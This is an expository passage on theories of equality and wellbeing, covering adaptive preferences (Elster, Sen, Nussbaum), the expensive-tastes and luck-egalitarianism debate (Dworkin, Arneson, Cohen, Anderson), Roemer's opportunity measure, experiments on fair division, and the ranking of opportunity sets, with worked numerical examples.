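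They also used real data from three schools to test whether students could gain by misreporting what they wanted. They found few or no significant opportunities at two schools, but a simple trick worked at the third. They then added a stricter version of the envy test, which ignores courses with a price of zero because anyone can have those, and this greatly reduced the opportunities for manipulation.

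*Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) points out that Course Match is demanding for students, who have to report detailed preferences, and that Budish's mechanism assumes all students should have about the same priority. Many universities want to favour students who are close to graduating, and some administrators would do this by giving them larger budgets.

Equal budgets also do not help a student who uses a wheelchair reach an upstairs classroom in a building with no lift. Extra tokens would not help either, so the university would have to move the class or install a lift.

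## Preferences that adapt to hardship, from 1982

Under Dworkin's insurance scheme, Cora's payment depends on what she could earn, so her contentment doesn't affect it. Contentment does affect measures that rely on people's own view of their lives. Cora rates her life 8 out of 10 although she cannot heat her home. If she does so because she has given up hope of being warm, her score seems a poor guide to how well she is doing.

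The social theorist Jon Elster called preferences of this kind *adaptive* in "Sour Grapes", his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection of 1982. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Someone who judges outcomes by preferences alone sees no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he thought he couldn't have them.

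### Elster, Sen and Nussbaum on what goes wrong

Elster thought the problem was how the preference arose. Wanting things that are out of reach is painful, and people relieve the pain by unconsciously changing what they want. He distinguished this process from several others that resemble it.

- *Learning.* A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he now knows both ways of life. He would normally keep that preference if he moved back, whereas an adaptive preference would change back with his options.
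- *Precommitment.* Some people marry partly to make leaving harder. They limit their options because of what they want, while in adaptation the limits come first.
- *Manipulation.* Rulers gain when their subjects want little, but Elster thought that subjects lower their wants mainly for their own relief.
- *Character planning.* A Stoic or a Buddhist sets out to want less. People who do this on purpose tend to find more good in what they have. Adaptation usually works by running down what they lack, and it often goes too far, so that they want even less than they could get.
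- *Wishful thinking.* A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a comforting belief about his situation. If he decides instead that the top job isn't worth having, he has changed his preference.

Sen was more concerned with measurement. In *Commodities and Capabilities* he argued that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score highly for happiness or satisfied desire, having learned to want only what is realistic and to enjoy small mercies. As with the cheerful A of his 1979 lecture, the reason for the person's contentment doesn't matter to the argument. Sen had only to show that utility can miss deprivation, so he didn't need a way to identify whose preferences are adaptive.

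Nussbaum focuses on what people fail to want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades, was paid less than the men, and did not protest. Nussbaum considers Jayamma's acceptance a problem because Jayamma is entitled to equal treatment. She does not object to adaptation in general. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, give up the wish and are probably better off without it.

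These accounts can disagree about the same person. If Cora trained herself to do without heating after reading the Stoics, Elster would accept her preference as her own, but Sen would still say that her score of 8 doesn't reflect her cold home, and Nussbaum would say that she lacks something every citizen should have. Elster would clearly count a failed singer who unconsciously comes to find opera dull as having an adaptive preference, but Nussbaum would not.

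### Satisfaction, desire and judgement

Hardship may change how satisfied people feel, what they want, or what they believe would make their lives better. Cora could give her life 8 in any of these situations:

| What has adapted | Satisfaction | Does she want a heating grant? | Does she think a warm home would improve her life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction and desire | 8 | No | Yes |
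| Satisfaction, desire and judgement | 8 | No | No |

A survey of satisfaction alone cannot distinguish these cases. In the middle row, Cora has given up on having a warm home and no longer wants one, but she would agree that she is worse off without it.

### Elster's tests and the Industrial Revolution

Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, meaning one that is truly the person's own, but he offered two partial tests. The first is that if someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it and knows that she is free not to, then a lack of alternatives did not produce the want. The second compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. A preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but no preference should reverse. For example, if the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he gave up on the grapes, he should not prefer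 strawberries to raspberries afterwards.

Suppose Ada used to prefer a job across the city to working from home. If the steps on the buses leave her indifferent between the two, she passes the test, but if she now prefers working from home, she fails. The test can give the wrong result, because she may have tried working from home and found that she likes it. To check, an evaluator could put ramps on the buses and see whether her old preference returns.

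Elster used the Industrial Revolution in Britain to argue that adaptation defeats utilitarianism. He supposed that industrialization made people materially better off and also made them want more. The numbers here are invented to fit his assumptions.

| Total satisfaction | Before industry | Early industry | Fuller industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| With industrial wants | 4 | 8 | 12 |

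People started with 10 units of utility and ended up with 8, yet they would not go back, because with their new wants the old life would give them only 4. If utility expresses only an order of preference, a utilitarian has nothing to recommend, since people prefer whichever life they are living. If utilities can be added up, industrialisation was a mistake because it lowered utility from 10 to 8.

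Elster found this unacceptable. He held that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, and that nobody wants to solve social problems with tranquillisers. He took people's frustration during early industrialisation as a sign that they had been freed from adaptive preferences, because what they now wanted most was something they did not yet have.

Elster also conceded a gap in his argument. Frustration can come from exaggerated hopes, and a utilitarian might dismiss such frustration because it rests on false beliefs. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Those soldiers may have started to hope for too much, or they may have stopped resigning themselves to their rank. The historical case is ambiguous in the same way, so it supports Elster only if readers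 already agree that people's new wants were their own.

### What people report about their health

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, and reported in Lal and Seal (1949), *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", while 45.6% of the widowers did. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, and Sen inferred that they had come to accept poor health as normal.

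The answers alone cannot show how healthy either group was. The widows may also have been younger, since girls often married much older men and widows seldom remarried.

In 2002 Sen made a similar comparison between Indian states, which *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes at length. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy in India, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and clinics, had one of the lowest rates. Disease by disease, Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen concluded that education and medical care make people better at noticing that they are ill.

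The pattern persisted in 2017–18, when Mukherjee (2024), in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar*, puts reported illness in Bihar at about 25 per 1,000 people, far below Kerala. But Bihar's men rank eighth among the major states for life expectancy, while its women rank sixteenth, so the low figure may be less misleading for men. Some of the extra illness reported in Kerala is probably real, because people who live longer have more years in which to be ill. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise one analysis in which the odds of reporting an ailment were more than four times as high for Keralans over 60 as for those aged 15 to 39.

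If lack of education hides illness, uneducated people should report less of it than educated people in the same country. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2009 with Indian survey data and found that people without schooling were 2.5 times as likely to report sickness in the previous 15 days as people who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues also found more reported illness among poorer people in data from 2014, although an earlier study had found more among better-off people in Kerala. These results count against the simplest form of Sen's explanation, but they don't rule out underreporting, because poor people may be even sicker than they say.

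To find out, researchers need to examine the people they survey. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared older people's ratings of their health with objective signs of illness and disability and found that the region where women lived affected how they perceived their health.

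This supports Sen's warning about health surveys, but it is weaker evidence of adaptive preferences. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and a person who doesn't know she has it has not resigned herself to it. In Elster's terms, she has misperceived her situation. Such misperception may explain much of the difference between Kerala and Bihar.

### Satisfaction after disability and poverty

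Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, can show whether satisfaction recovers after a setback. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a shorter time. Their satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations (a unit based on how much scores usually vary) and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does happiness adapt?*, found more recovery in British data, estimating that people regained 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

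The evidence on whether people adapt is clearer for poverty. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) used records of almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. People's satisfaction fell when they became poor and hardly recovered while they stayed poor.

These studies make it hard to believe that adults generally get used to hardship. But they provide little evidence about Cora, because she grew up poor and a panel study needs a score from before the hardship began.

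Even a full recovery in people's ratings of their lives would be open to interpretation. Suppose Ada rated her life 7 before she used a wheelchair, 4 soon afterwards and 6 now. She may enjoy life more because she has found new pleasures. She may feel just as she did when she answered 4, but now use 6 to mean "good, for someone who can't get about". Or she may feel calmer because she has stopped expecting to go anywhere.

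Researchers can partly check for a change in how people use the scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese reported more say, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Respondents also rated how much say imaginary people in short stories had. When King's team used those ratings to put everyone on a common scale, the Mexicans ranked higher.

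In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. They found that people use scales very differently, and that correcting for this changed some standard results about wellbeing.

Another check is to ask people whether they are more satisfied than they were a year ago, and compare their answers with the change in their scores. But in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2022) found that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse.

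Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, compared how different groups among 2,311 Indian adults valued the same described states of health. A state got a value of 0.7 if a respondent thought ten years in it would be as good as seven years in perfect health. Values varied with age, religion and home state, among other factors, but not with wealth or education. People who were ill rated a given state as worse than healthy people did, although adaptation might lead one to expect the opposite. Jyani and colleagues conclude that differences in social position do not explain inequalities in reported illness. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because a person can value a described illness as others do and still fail to notice it in herself.

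None of these corrections can distinguish contentment from resignation. If Ada has given up on going out and now feels calm, her report of 6 may accurately describe her feelings.

### Paternalism, bargaining and reasonable adjustment

An evaluator who calls Cora's preference adaptive seems to be claiming to know what is good for her better than she does. Nussbaum can reply that governments should offer capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so nobody has to turn the heating on. This is a good answer when the offer costs Cora nothing, but a weaker one when the money has another use. If the city pays for heating and Cora would rather have had the cash, officials have overruled her without forcing her to do anything.

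In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that women who accept some deprivation are often making a considered choice among bad options, and that outsiders often mistake this for a damaged preference. For example, a woman may eat less than her husband because she cannot risk losing his support. She knows that she is hungry and would eat more if it were safe. Khader does not deny that the woman is deprived, but she objects to blaming the woman's preferences, because that encourages officials to try to change her attitudes when the problem is her lack of good options.

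Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preference but narrows it to preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that people form in bad conditions and that they would probably change in better ones. She argues that practitioners should start by presuming that people want to flourish, and should find out what is wrong by talking with them. Her account still depends on some public view of what flourishing requires, so it reduces the risk of paternalism without removing it.

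Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), denies that adapting to one's options is usually irrational. People constantly fit their careers and hobbies to what is possible, often without noticing, and few are making a mistake. He proposes that an adaptive preference deserves respect if the person endorses it on reflection. This test handles the failed singer better than Elster's account does, since she may be glad to have lost interest in opera. But endorsement can adapt too. A woman who grew up believing that she deserves less than her brothers might reflect carefully and still endorse eating last. Bruckner's test seems most reliable when the person has known something better, and least reliable when the deprivation began in childhood.

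### Whether preferences survive the objection

Adaptation gives a strong reason not to judge people's lives by satisfaction scores alone. It is a weaker objection to measures based on preferences. If Cora's satisfaction has adapted but her preferences have not, she still wants a warm home, and a measure based on her ranking of possible lives will count the cold against her. Economists later developed one such measure, equivalent income. This kind of measure also works for Khader's hungry woman, provided it uses what she would prefer if she had better options, rather than wishes inferred from what she does now.

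The objection applies to preferences when hardship has changed a person's desires or her judgement about what is good for her. An evaluator then has to look into how she came to think as she does, ask what she would want after living with more options, or overrule her. There is little direct evidence about how often hardship changes people's desires or judgements in this way, since most studies measure satisfaction or reported illness.

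Abandoning utility does not fully avoid the problem. Elster pointed out that Rawls's index of primary goods relies on preferences, so adaptation could distort it too. Sen's proposal to weigh capabilities through public discussion faces a similar risk. Elster warned that people who disagree with a majority often adopt its view just to relieve their discomfort, so even a unanimous decision may come from conformity. If people who have lived with cold homes come to share their neighbours' view that heating is a luxury, a public discussion could give warmth very little weight.

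## The dispute over expensive tastes and responsibility, from the 1980s

Unlike Cora, whom hardship has made easy to satisfy, Ben has an expensive taste. Rawls and Dworkin both denied that he has a claim to extra money, and they took cases like his as a reason to stop measuring welfare. Other egalitarians thought this was the wrong conclusion, and that what matters is whether Ben could have avoided his taste.

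### Louis and the plovers' eggs

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagined a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, and the others are a playboy with expensive tastes, a would-be politician, a poet with humble needs and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants his children to have equal welfare, he must leave extra money to the playboy as well as the blind child. Dworkin expected most people to accept the blind child's claim and reject the playboy's, with the politician's and the sculptor's somewhere in between.

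Dworkin argued first that no definition of welfare makes equal welfare an attractive goal. Equal enjoyment would leave people unequal in things they care about more, since a scholar may gladly give up pleasure for her work. Equal success in life as a whole is also unattractive as a goal. Jack and Jill might have the same health, money and daily enjoyment, but Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is full of value, while Jill has read Nietzsche and thinks hers is worth little. Nobody would move money from Jack to Jill for that reason. Dworkin concluded that such comparisons matter only when people have reasonable grounds for regret. But they can't know what it is reasonable to regret until they know what share of resources is fair, which the theory was supposed to determine.

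In *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, May (1995) separates this from a further argument, which grants that welfare can be workably defined. In it, Louis lives in a society that keeps everyone's welfare equal, and he sets out to acquire a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, the diet in Arrow's 1973 example. He thinks a refined life is better even if it scores lower on his society's measure, so he isn't being foolish. Once he has the taste, however, his welfare falls and the others have to pay to restore it. Dworkin thought the others could justify refusing only by saying that Louis wants more than his fair share, defined independently of welfare, and this pointed towards equal resources.

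### Equal opportunity for welfare

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) proposed equalising people's *opportunities* for welfare, which let him deny Louis extra resources while keeping welfare as the measure. He defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm deliberation with full information, but he allowed for tastes that are too fixed to change. On his view, a friend with firmly lowbrow tastes should get cheap wine for his birthday rather than a volume of Shelley, even if ideal deliberation would have made him love poetry.

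Arneson pictured each person's options at the start of adult life as a decision tree.

1. The person chooses among several actions, each of which leads to various outcomes with known probabilities.
2. Each outcome brings a new set of choices, and so on until the end of life.
3. Every path through the tree is a possible life, with an expected level of welfare.
4. Two people have equal opportunity if their best paths offer the same expected welfare, and so do their second-best paths, and so on down to the worst.

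Suppose Louis and his sister can each expect a welfare of 8 if they keep plain tastes and 5 if they cultivate costly ones. Louis cultivates costly tastes and ends up with 5, while his sister keeps plain ones and ends up with 8. He has no claim to compensation, because their decision trees were equivalent. A man who has never been able to enjoy anything but claret does have a claim, because his best path offers only 5.

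People also differ in how well they can use their options. Some have to struggle with arithmetic or temptation to make a prudent choice that others find easy. Arneson wanted society to adjust for such differences unless they are a person's own fault. Guardrails at cliff edges do this for the inattentive, and compulsory pension saving does it for the short-sighted. According to a reading guide from Stanford University, children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. Arneson compares people only from the start of adulthood, so someone who neglected school at ten and now has worse prospects can still claim help.

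On this measure, Ada has a claim if buses with steps lower her prospects of welfare, and Ben has one if he never had a realistic chance to enjoy cheaper pleasures. Cora has one if she would want a warm home after thinking it through with full information.

Arneson thought Sen was right to look beyond goods, but doubted that an evaluator could weigh capabilities without consulting people's preferences. The ability to trek to the South Pole is worth nothing to someone who will never want to go. But he conceded that a theory based on preferences probably needs an account of how people form preferences in a healthy way, and that this account could not rest on preferences.

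In 1995 Arneson corrected his earlier claim that once people have equal opportunity, any later inequality lies within their control. Two people can have the same prospects and make the same prudent choices, yet only one is struck by lightning. A stricter rule would require prudent people to end up with equal welfare, but it would also rule out the inequality that results when two equally placed people freely make a bet and one loses. Arneson called the choice between the two rules a tricky matter. He also discussed an example from the philosopher Brian Barry, in which nurses secretly shuffle newborn babies between rich and poor families, so that every baby has the same prospects until the shuffle is over. Arneson thought such a society still far from just, though a little better than it would be without the nurses.

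### Cohen's line between choice and luck

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, thought neither welfare nor resources could be the whole answer, and illustrated this with a man whose legs are paralysed and who needs an expensive wheelchair. Like Sen with his cheerful A, Cohen thought egalitarians would help the man however happy he was. The example counts against equality of welfare and also against equal opportunity for welfare, because someone as cheerful as Dickens's Tiny Tim has abundant opportunity for happiness.

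The man also has a problem with his arms. He can move them better than most people can, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine prevents. Cohen was sure that egalitarians would pay for the medicine too, even though the man can move his arms very well. Someone who counts only resources can say that he lacks the capacity to move them *without pain*. Cohen replied that this describes a welfare problem in the language of resources, which seems right.

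Cohen proposed *equal access to advantage*, where advantage includes both resources and welfare. People have a claim when they are disadvantaged in either way and the disadvantage does not reflect their own choice. Cohen therefore opposed subsidising Louis, who had schooled himself into his expensive taste. But he would help Paul, who loves photography and cannot afford it. Paul's neighbour Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. On Dworkin's view, Paul is owed nothing, since he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. But Paul hates fishing and cannot help it, so Cohen thought the community should subsidise his photography, as many towns already subsidise leisure facilities.

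Cohen also accused Dworkin of inconsistency. In Dworkin's example, Adrian can earn a living from work he finds satisfying and Claude cannot, because of what other people demand. Dworkin thought Claude's disadvantage called for redress. Other people's demands also affect the price of hobbies. If many people fish and few take photographs, mass production makes fishing tackle cheap, while cameras remain expensive. Cohen thought it absurd to compensate people for the cost of satisfying work but not for the cost of satisfying leisure.

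On Cohen's measure, Ada should have her ramps no matter how cheerful she is. Ben's claim depends on how he acquired his taste. Cora's discomfort counts in its own right, because Cohen thought the case for helping poor people in Britain with winter electricity bills rested partly on the discomfort itself. Anything the cold prevents her from doing also counts.

Combining two kinds of advantage brings back the weighting problem. Dworkin had imagined a man called Jude, who began with very modest desires, then read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights in Spain. Even with this new taste, Jude needs less money than other people to be equally satisfied. Arneson's principle would keep him poor, because he could have kept his old desires. Dworkin's would give him a full share. Cohen would pay for the trip but expect Jude to accept somewhat less than a full share. The verdict is appealing, but Cohen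 gave no rule for reaching it. He admitted that he disliked the "unlovely heterogeneity" of advantage and could not say systematically what belonged in it.

If justice depends on what people genuinely choose, he wrote, political philosophers may be "up to our necks in the free will problem", and that is just tough luck. He added that choices can be more or less genuine. For example, the more relevant information a person had when choosing, the less they can complain about the result. May objects that the line between choice and luck depends on a contested view of the person, which citizens with different philosophies cannot all accept as a basis for public policy.

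### Can a taste be bad luck?

Dworkin distinguished between a person and their circumstances. He thought that tastes, except for unwanted cravings, belong to the person, because people identify with them. Someone who loves opera doesn't regard this love as a handicap and would find it odd to ask for compensation for it.

Cohen answered that people can endorse a taste and still regret its price. The opera lover would, if possible, keep the love of opera and make the tickets cheaper. Arneson gave a similar example, in which a government subsidises two poor tribes that differ only in their rituals. One uses peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote soars, members of the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning their religion. These examples seem to defeat the claim that identifying with a taste rules out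 compensation.

Dworkin then attacked the idea of choice. Louis chose to cultivate a taste for plovers' eggs because he already wanted to be refined, and he did not choose that desire. If unchosen preferences give people claims, Louis has a claim after all, and equal opportunity for welfare becomes equal welfare again. Arneson had accepted a version of this, noting that the two ideals are equivalent if nobody really controls what they do. Cohen can reply that Louis knew the taste was expensive and could easily have stopped, so he has at most a weak claim.

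Cohen returned to the subject in "Expensive Taste Rides Again", his chapter in *Dworkin and his critics* (2004), which also contains Dworkin's replies. He distinguished tastes that a person simply has from tastes that express a judgement about what is worthwhile. A music lover could perhaps train herself out of a taste of the second kind, but Cohen thought it unreasonable to expect this, because it would alienate her from something deep in her. He therefore held that she may have a claim to compensation even if she could change her taste and refuses to, because it is her bad luck that the music she loves is expensive.

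Cohen and Dworkin still disagree about prices. In the island auction, the arrival of a second fish lover left the first with less food than the fruit lover, though the first did nothing to cause this. Cohen regards this as bad luck and grounds for a claim, but Dworkin still counts their shares as equal. Dworkin can explain why people who want something scarce should take account of what others give up when they get it. It is less clear why those who happen to share a popular taste should bear the whole burden of the scarcity.

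### Abandoned gamblers and insulting pity

In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked both sides in *What Is the Point of Equality?* She gave the name "luck egalitarianism" to the view that justice should remove the effects of bad luck but let people bear the consequences of their choices, and applied the label to Dworkin as well as to Arneson and Cohen.

Her first objection was that luck egalitarianism is too harsh. Under it, a gambler who loses everything has no claim to help, and neither does an uninsured driver lying injured at the roadside after causing a crash with an illegal turn. People who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives have also made a choice, so luck egalitarians would apparently leave them to depend on whoever earns the money.

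Anderson also argued that luck egalitarians insult the people they help. People qualify for help only if, through no fault of their own, they have worse bodies, talents or personalities than others. Anderson imagined a State Equality Board sending letters with its cheques to tell disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's, and to tell the untalented that others do not value what they can produce. Pogge later made a similar complaint about Sen's approach.

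Anderson thought egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society in which people relate to one another as equals. She would guarantee everyone, throughout their lives, the capabilities they need to take part as equal citizens, regardless of why they lacked them. The driver gets his operation, and Ada gets a bus she can board because citizens need to get around. Ben gets no money for fine wine, since nobody needs it to take part as an equal.

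Luck egalitarians have a partial answer to the charge of harshness. Cohen said from the start that he was describing what people should have equal amounts of *so far as equality matters*, which leaves room for other values, so a hospital can treat the careless driver because he is dying. But Cohen contrasted justice with charity, so the treatment might count only as charity, and Anderson wanted the driver to have a right to it. Arneson had already sketched a view that goes further, in which justice aims to raise people's wellbeing and gives extra weight both to those who are badly off and to those who are more deserving. On that view, a careless driver near death would still have a strong claim to treatment, because his fault weakens the claim without cancelling it.

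Luck egalitarians can answer the charge of insult more easily in practice than in theory. A city can build ramps without telling anyone that their life is defective, and Roemer and Trannoy argue that officials need not even ask people about their circumstances. Anderson could still object to the reason for the policy. A luck egalitarian builds the ramps to make up for bad luck, whereas she would build them because shutting some citizens out treats them as inferiors.

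### Roemer's comparison of effort

In 1993, Roemer tried to turn the distinction between choice and luck into something a government could calculate. He divides a population into *types*. People of the same type share the same circumstances, which are facts outside their control that affect how they do. Effort is harder to measure because circumstances influence it. A child whose parents never finished school may study less because nobody at home expects her to study more. Roemer therefore compares people by how their effort *ranks* within their own type, instead of by their raw effort.

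The table uses invented figures for three children of graduates and three children of non-graduates. In each cell the graduates' child comes first.

| Effort rank within type | Weekly hours of study | Adult income now | Adult income with scholarships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 / 2 | £30,000 / £16,000 | £27,000 / £20,000 |
| Middle | 12 / 6 | £38,000 / £22,000 | £33,000 / £26,000 |
| Highest | 16 / 10 | £46,000 / £30,000 | £39,000 / £33,000 |

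Roemer treats a non-graduate's child who studies for 10 hours a week as having tried harder than a graduate's child who studies for 12, because the first child is at the top of her type and the second is in the middle of hers. Opportunities are unequal when people at the same rank in different types have different outcomes, as they do in every row. Roemer allows inequality down a column because it reflects effort.

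To compare policies, he finds the lowest income at each rank and averages these figures over all the ranks. In symbols, he chooses the policy φ that maximises

∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ

where vₜ(π, φ) is the income of someone at rank π in type t. The present policy scores £22,667 and the scholarships score £26,333, so he favours the scholarships, although they lower average income from £30,333 to £29,667.

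Roemer and Trannoy apply the method to an imaginary health service with $3,000 to spend per person. A quarter of the population is poor. Both rich and poor people can get cancer, but only the poor catch tuberculosis, and a healthier way of life lowers the risk in both groups. To maximise average life expectancy, the service should spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Under Roemer's rule, it should instead spend $686 and $13,027, which brings the life expectancies of rich and poor people at the same rank to within a year of each other. Everyone with the same disease gets the same treatment, so doctors don't need to ask patients about their background or habits. This is Roemer and Trannoy's reply to Anderson's worry about intrusion, although researchers must still survey a sample of the population.

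The drawback of ranking is that Roemer counts any difference within a type as effort. If the types record only parents' education, the effects of a child's illness or an inspiring teacher will be counted as laziness or hard work. Roemer and Trannoy therefore treat such estimates as a lower limit on inequality of opportunity. They leave each society to decide what its citizens are responsible for, which avoids the free will problem. But if a society wrongly blames people for their poverty, the calculation will also treat that poverty as their responsibility.

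### Compensation against reward

Luck egalitarians say that bad circumstances deserve compensation, but they have said much less about how far effort should be rewarded. In the mid-1990s Fleurbaey and the economist Walter Bossert showed that a natural answer can make full compensation impossible. In one example, four workers have different hourly wages and hours, with wages depending on inborn talent and hours being a free choice.

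| | 20 hours a week | 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| £10 an hour | £200 | £400 |
| £20 an hour | £400 | £800 |

*Full compensation* requires that people who work the same hours end up with the same income. *Neutral reward* requires the government to correct for talent only, so that people with the same talent receive or pay the same amount, whatever their hours. For example, each low-wage worker might receive t pounds and each high-wage worker might pay t.

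- For those working 20 hours, compensation requires 200 + t = 400 − t, so t is £100.
- For those working 40 hours, it requires 400 + t = 800 − t, so t is £200.

No single value of t satisfies both requirements, because talent and effort multiply each other. If talent added £200 a week regardless of hours, a transfer of £100 would satisfy both.

One option is to pay everyone £15 an hour, which gives £300 for 20 hours and £600 for 40. This fully compensates for differences in talent, but the low-wage worker's subsidy doubles when her hours double. The other is to set t at £100 for everybody. Rewards are then neutral, but those who work 40 hours get £500 or £700 depending on their talent.

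Fleurbaey defends the neutral principle as a guide to how to reward effort. Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of just rewards, and think considerations other than equal opportunity should decide the question. They mention Cohen's later suggestion that even fairly earned inequalities should be reduced if they grow large enough to strain a community. Their caution seems wise, because the principle is neutral relative to what the market pays, and what the market pays for an extra hour's work also depends on what other people happen to want.

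### How people divide things in experiments

Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In one version, the two men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Giving Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest gives each man 800 milligrams, and 82% of respondents thought this was the just division.

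In another version the numbers described tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and disliked avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Only 28% chose the same division as before. The most popular answer, with 35%, gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which maximises the total value but gives Jones twice as much of it as Smith. Only 2% had chosen that division when the numbers described needs.

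A welfarist who treats the numbers as utilities should answer both versions the same way, so the result is evidence against welfarism as a description of what people believe. The comparison is imperfect because willingness to pay can depend on wealth as well as enjoyment. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between Dworkin's view and Cohen's, because respondents weren't told whether Jones and Smith could have avoided their tastes.

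Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) studied choice more directly in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*. Norwegian students decided how much money to invest, and chance determined whether an investment doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students and asked each to propose a division of the pair's total. For example, a student who invested 200 kroner and doubled it would have produced 400 kroner, the same as a student who invested 100 and quadrupled it.

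| View | The one who invested 200 | The one who invested 100 | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide equally whatever happened | 400 | 400 | 44% |
| Divide in proportion to the amount invested | 533 | 267 | 38% |
| Let each keep what they produced | 400 | 400 | 18% |

Only those who divide according to investment separate choice from luck as Cohen would. The other two views, dividing equally and letting students keep what they produced, give the same result in this case. But if both students had invested 200, equal division would give them 600 each, while letting them keep what they produced would give one 400 and the other 800.

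Cappelen and other colleagues studied gambling in *Just Luck* (2013). Most participants favoured some redistribution after the results of people's risk-taking were known. Many distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to choice. They were willing to redistribute between lucky and unlucky risk-takers, but not between risk-takers and people who had played safe. This is closer to Fleurbaey's proposal to pool gamblers' results than to Dworkin's view that losers should bear their losses.

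Views about which inequalities are fair vary by country. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked members of the public in the United States and Norway whether to redistribute earnings between two workers. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance than from a lottery. Americans accepted more inequality overall, and Norwegians were much more likely to divide the earnings equally whatever the source of the inequality.

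Few people seem to correct for circumstances as Roemer does. In *Shallow Meritocracy* (2025), Peter Andre asked Americans how much money workers deserved for their effort when some had faced worse incentives to work hard. Participants rewarded the same effort equally, whatever the incentives. Some thought this was fair in principle. Others understood that circumstances had affected workers' choices but didn't correct for this because they couldn't know what each worker would have done on equal terms. A government that let public opinion decide what people are responsible for might therefore ignore the influence of circumstances on effort, which Roemer's ranks are meant to remove.

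## Ranking sets of options by the freedom they give, from 1990

Arneson, Cohen and Sen all judge how well off people are partly by what is open to them, not only by how they end up. An evaluator who follows them has to rank *opportunity sets*, the sets of options from which people can choose. That is easy if one set contains everything in the other and something more. Ranking is harder when neither set contains the other, as when Ada can travel only by taxi and her neighbour only by bus or bicycle.

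### The best option and the value of flexibility

Economists usually value a set of options by its best option, a rule they call *indirect utility*. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a new graduate who wants above all to be a civil engineer. By this rule she does equally well whether she picks engineering from a long list of careers or it is the only career open to her, even if her society bars women from all the others.

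Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, when their tastes may have changed. Suppose Ada can keep open a job across the city, a job at home, or both. She thinks she is equally likely to want company or quiet next year.

| What she keeps open | Value if she wants company | Value if she wants quiet | Average |
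|---|---|---|---|
| City job | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Home job | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Having both is worth more than having either, which can never happen if a set is worth its best option by one fixed preference. In symbols, the value of a set A is

V(A) = Σ pₛ × max uₛ(x)

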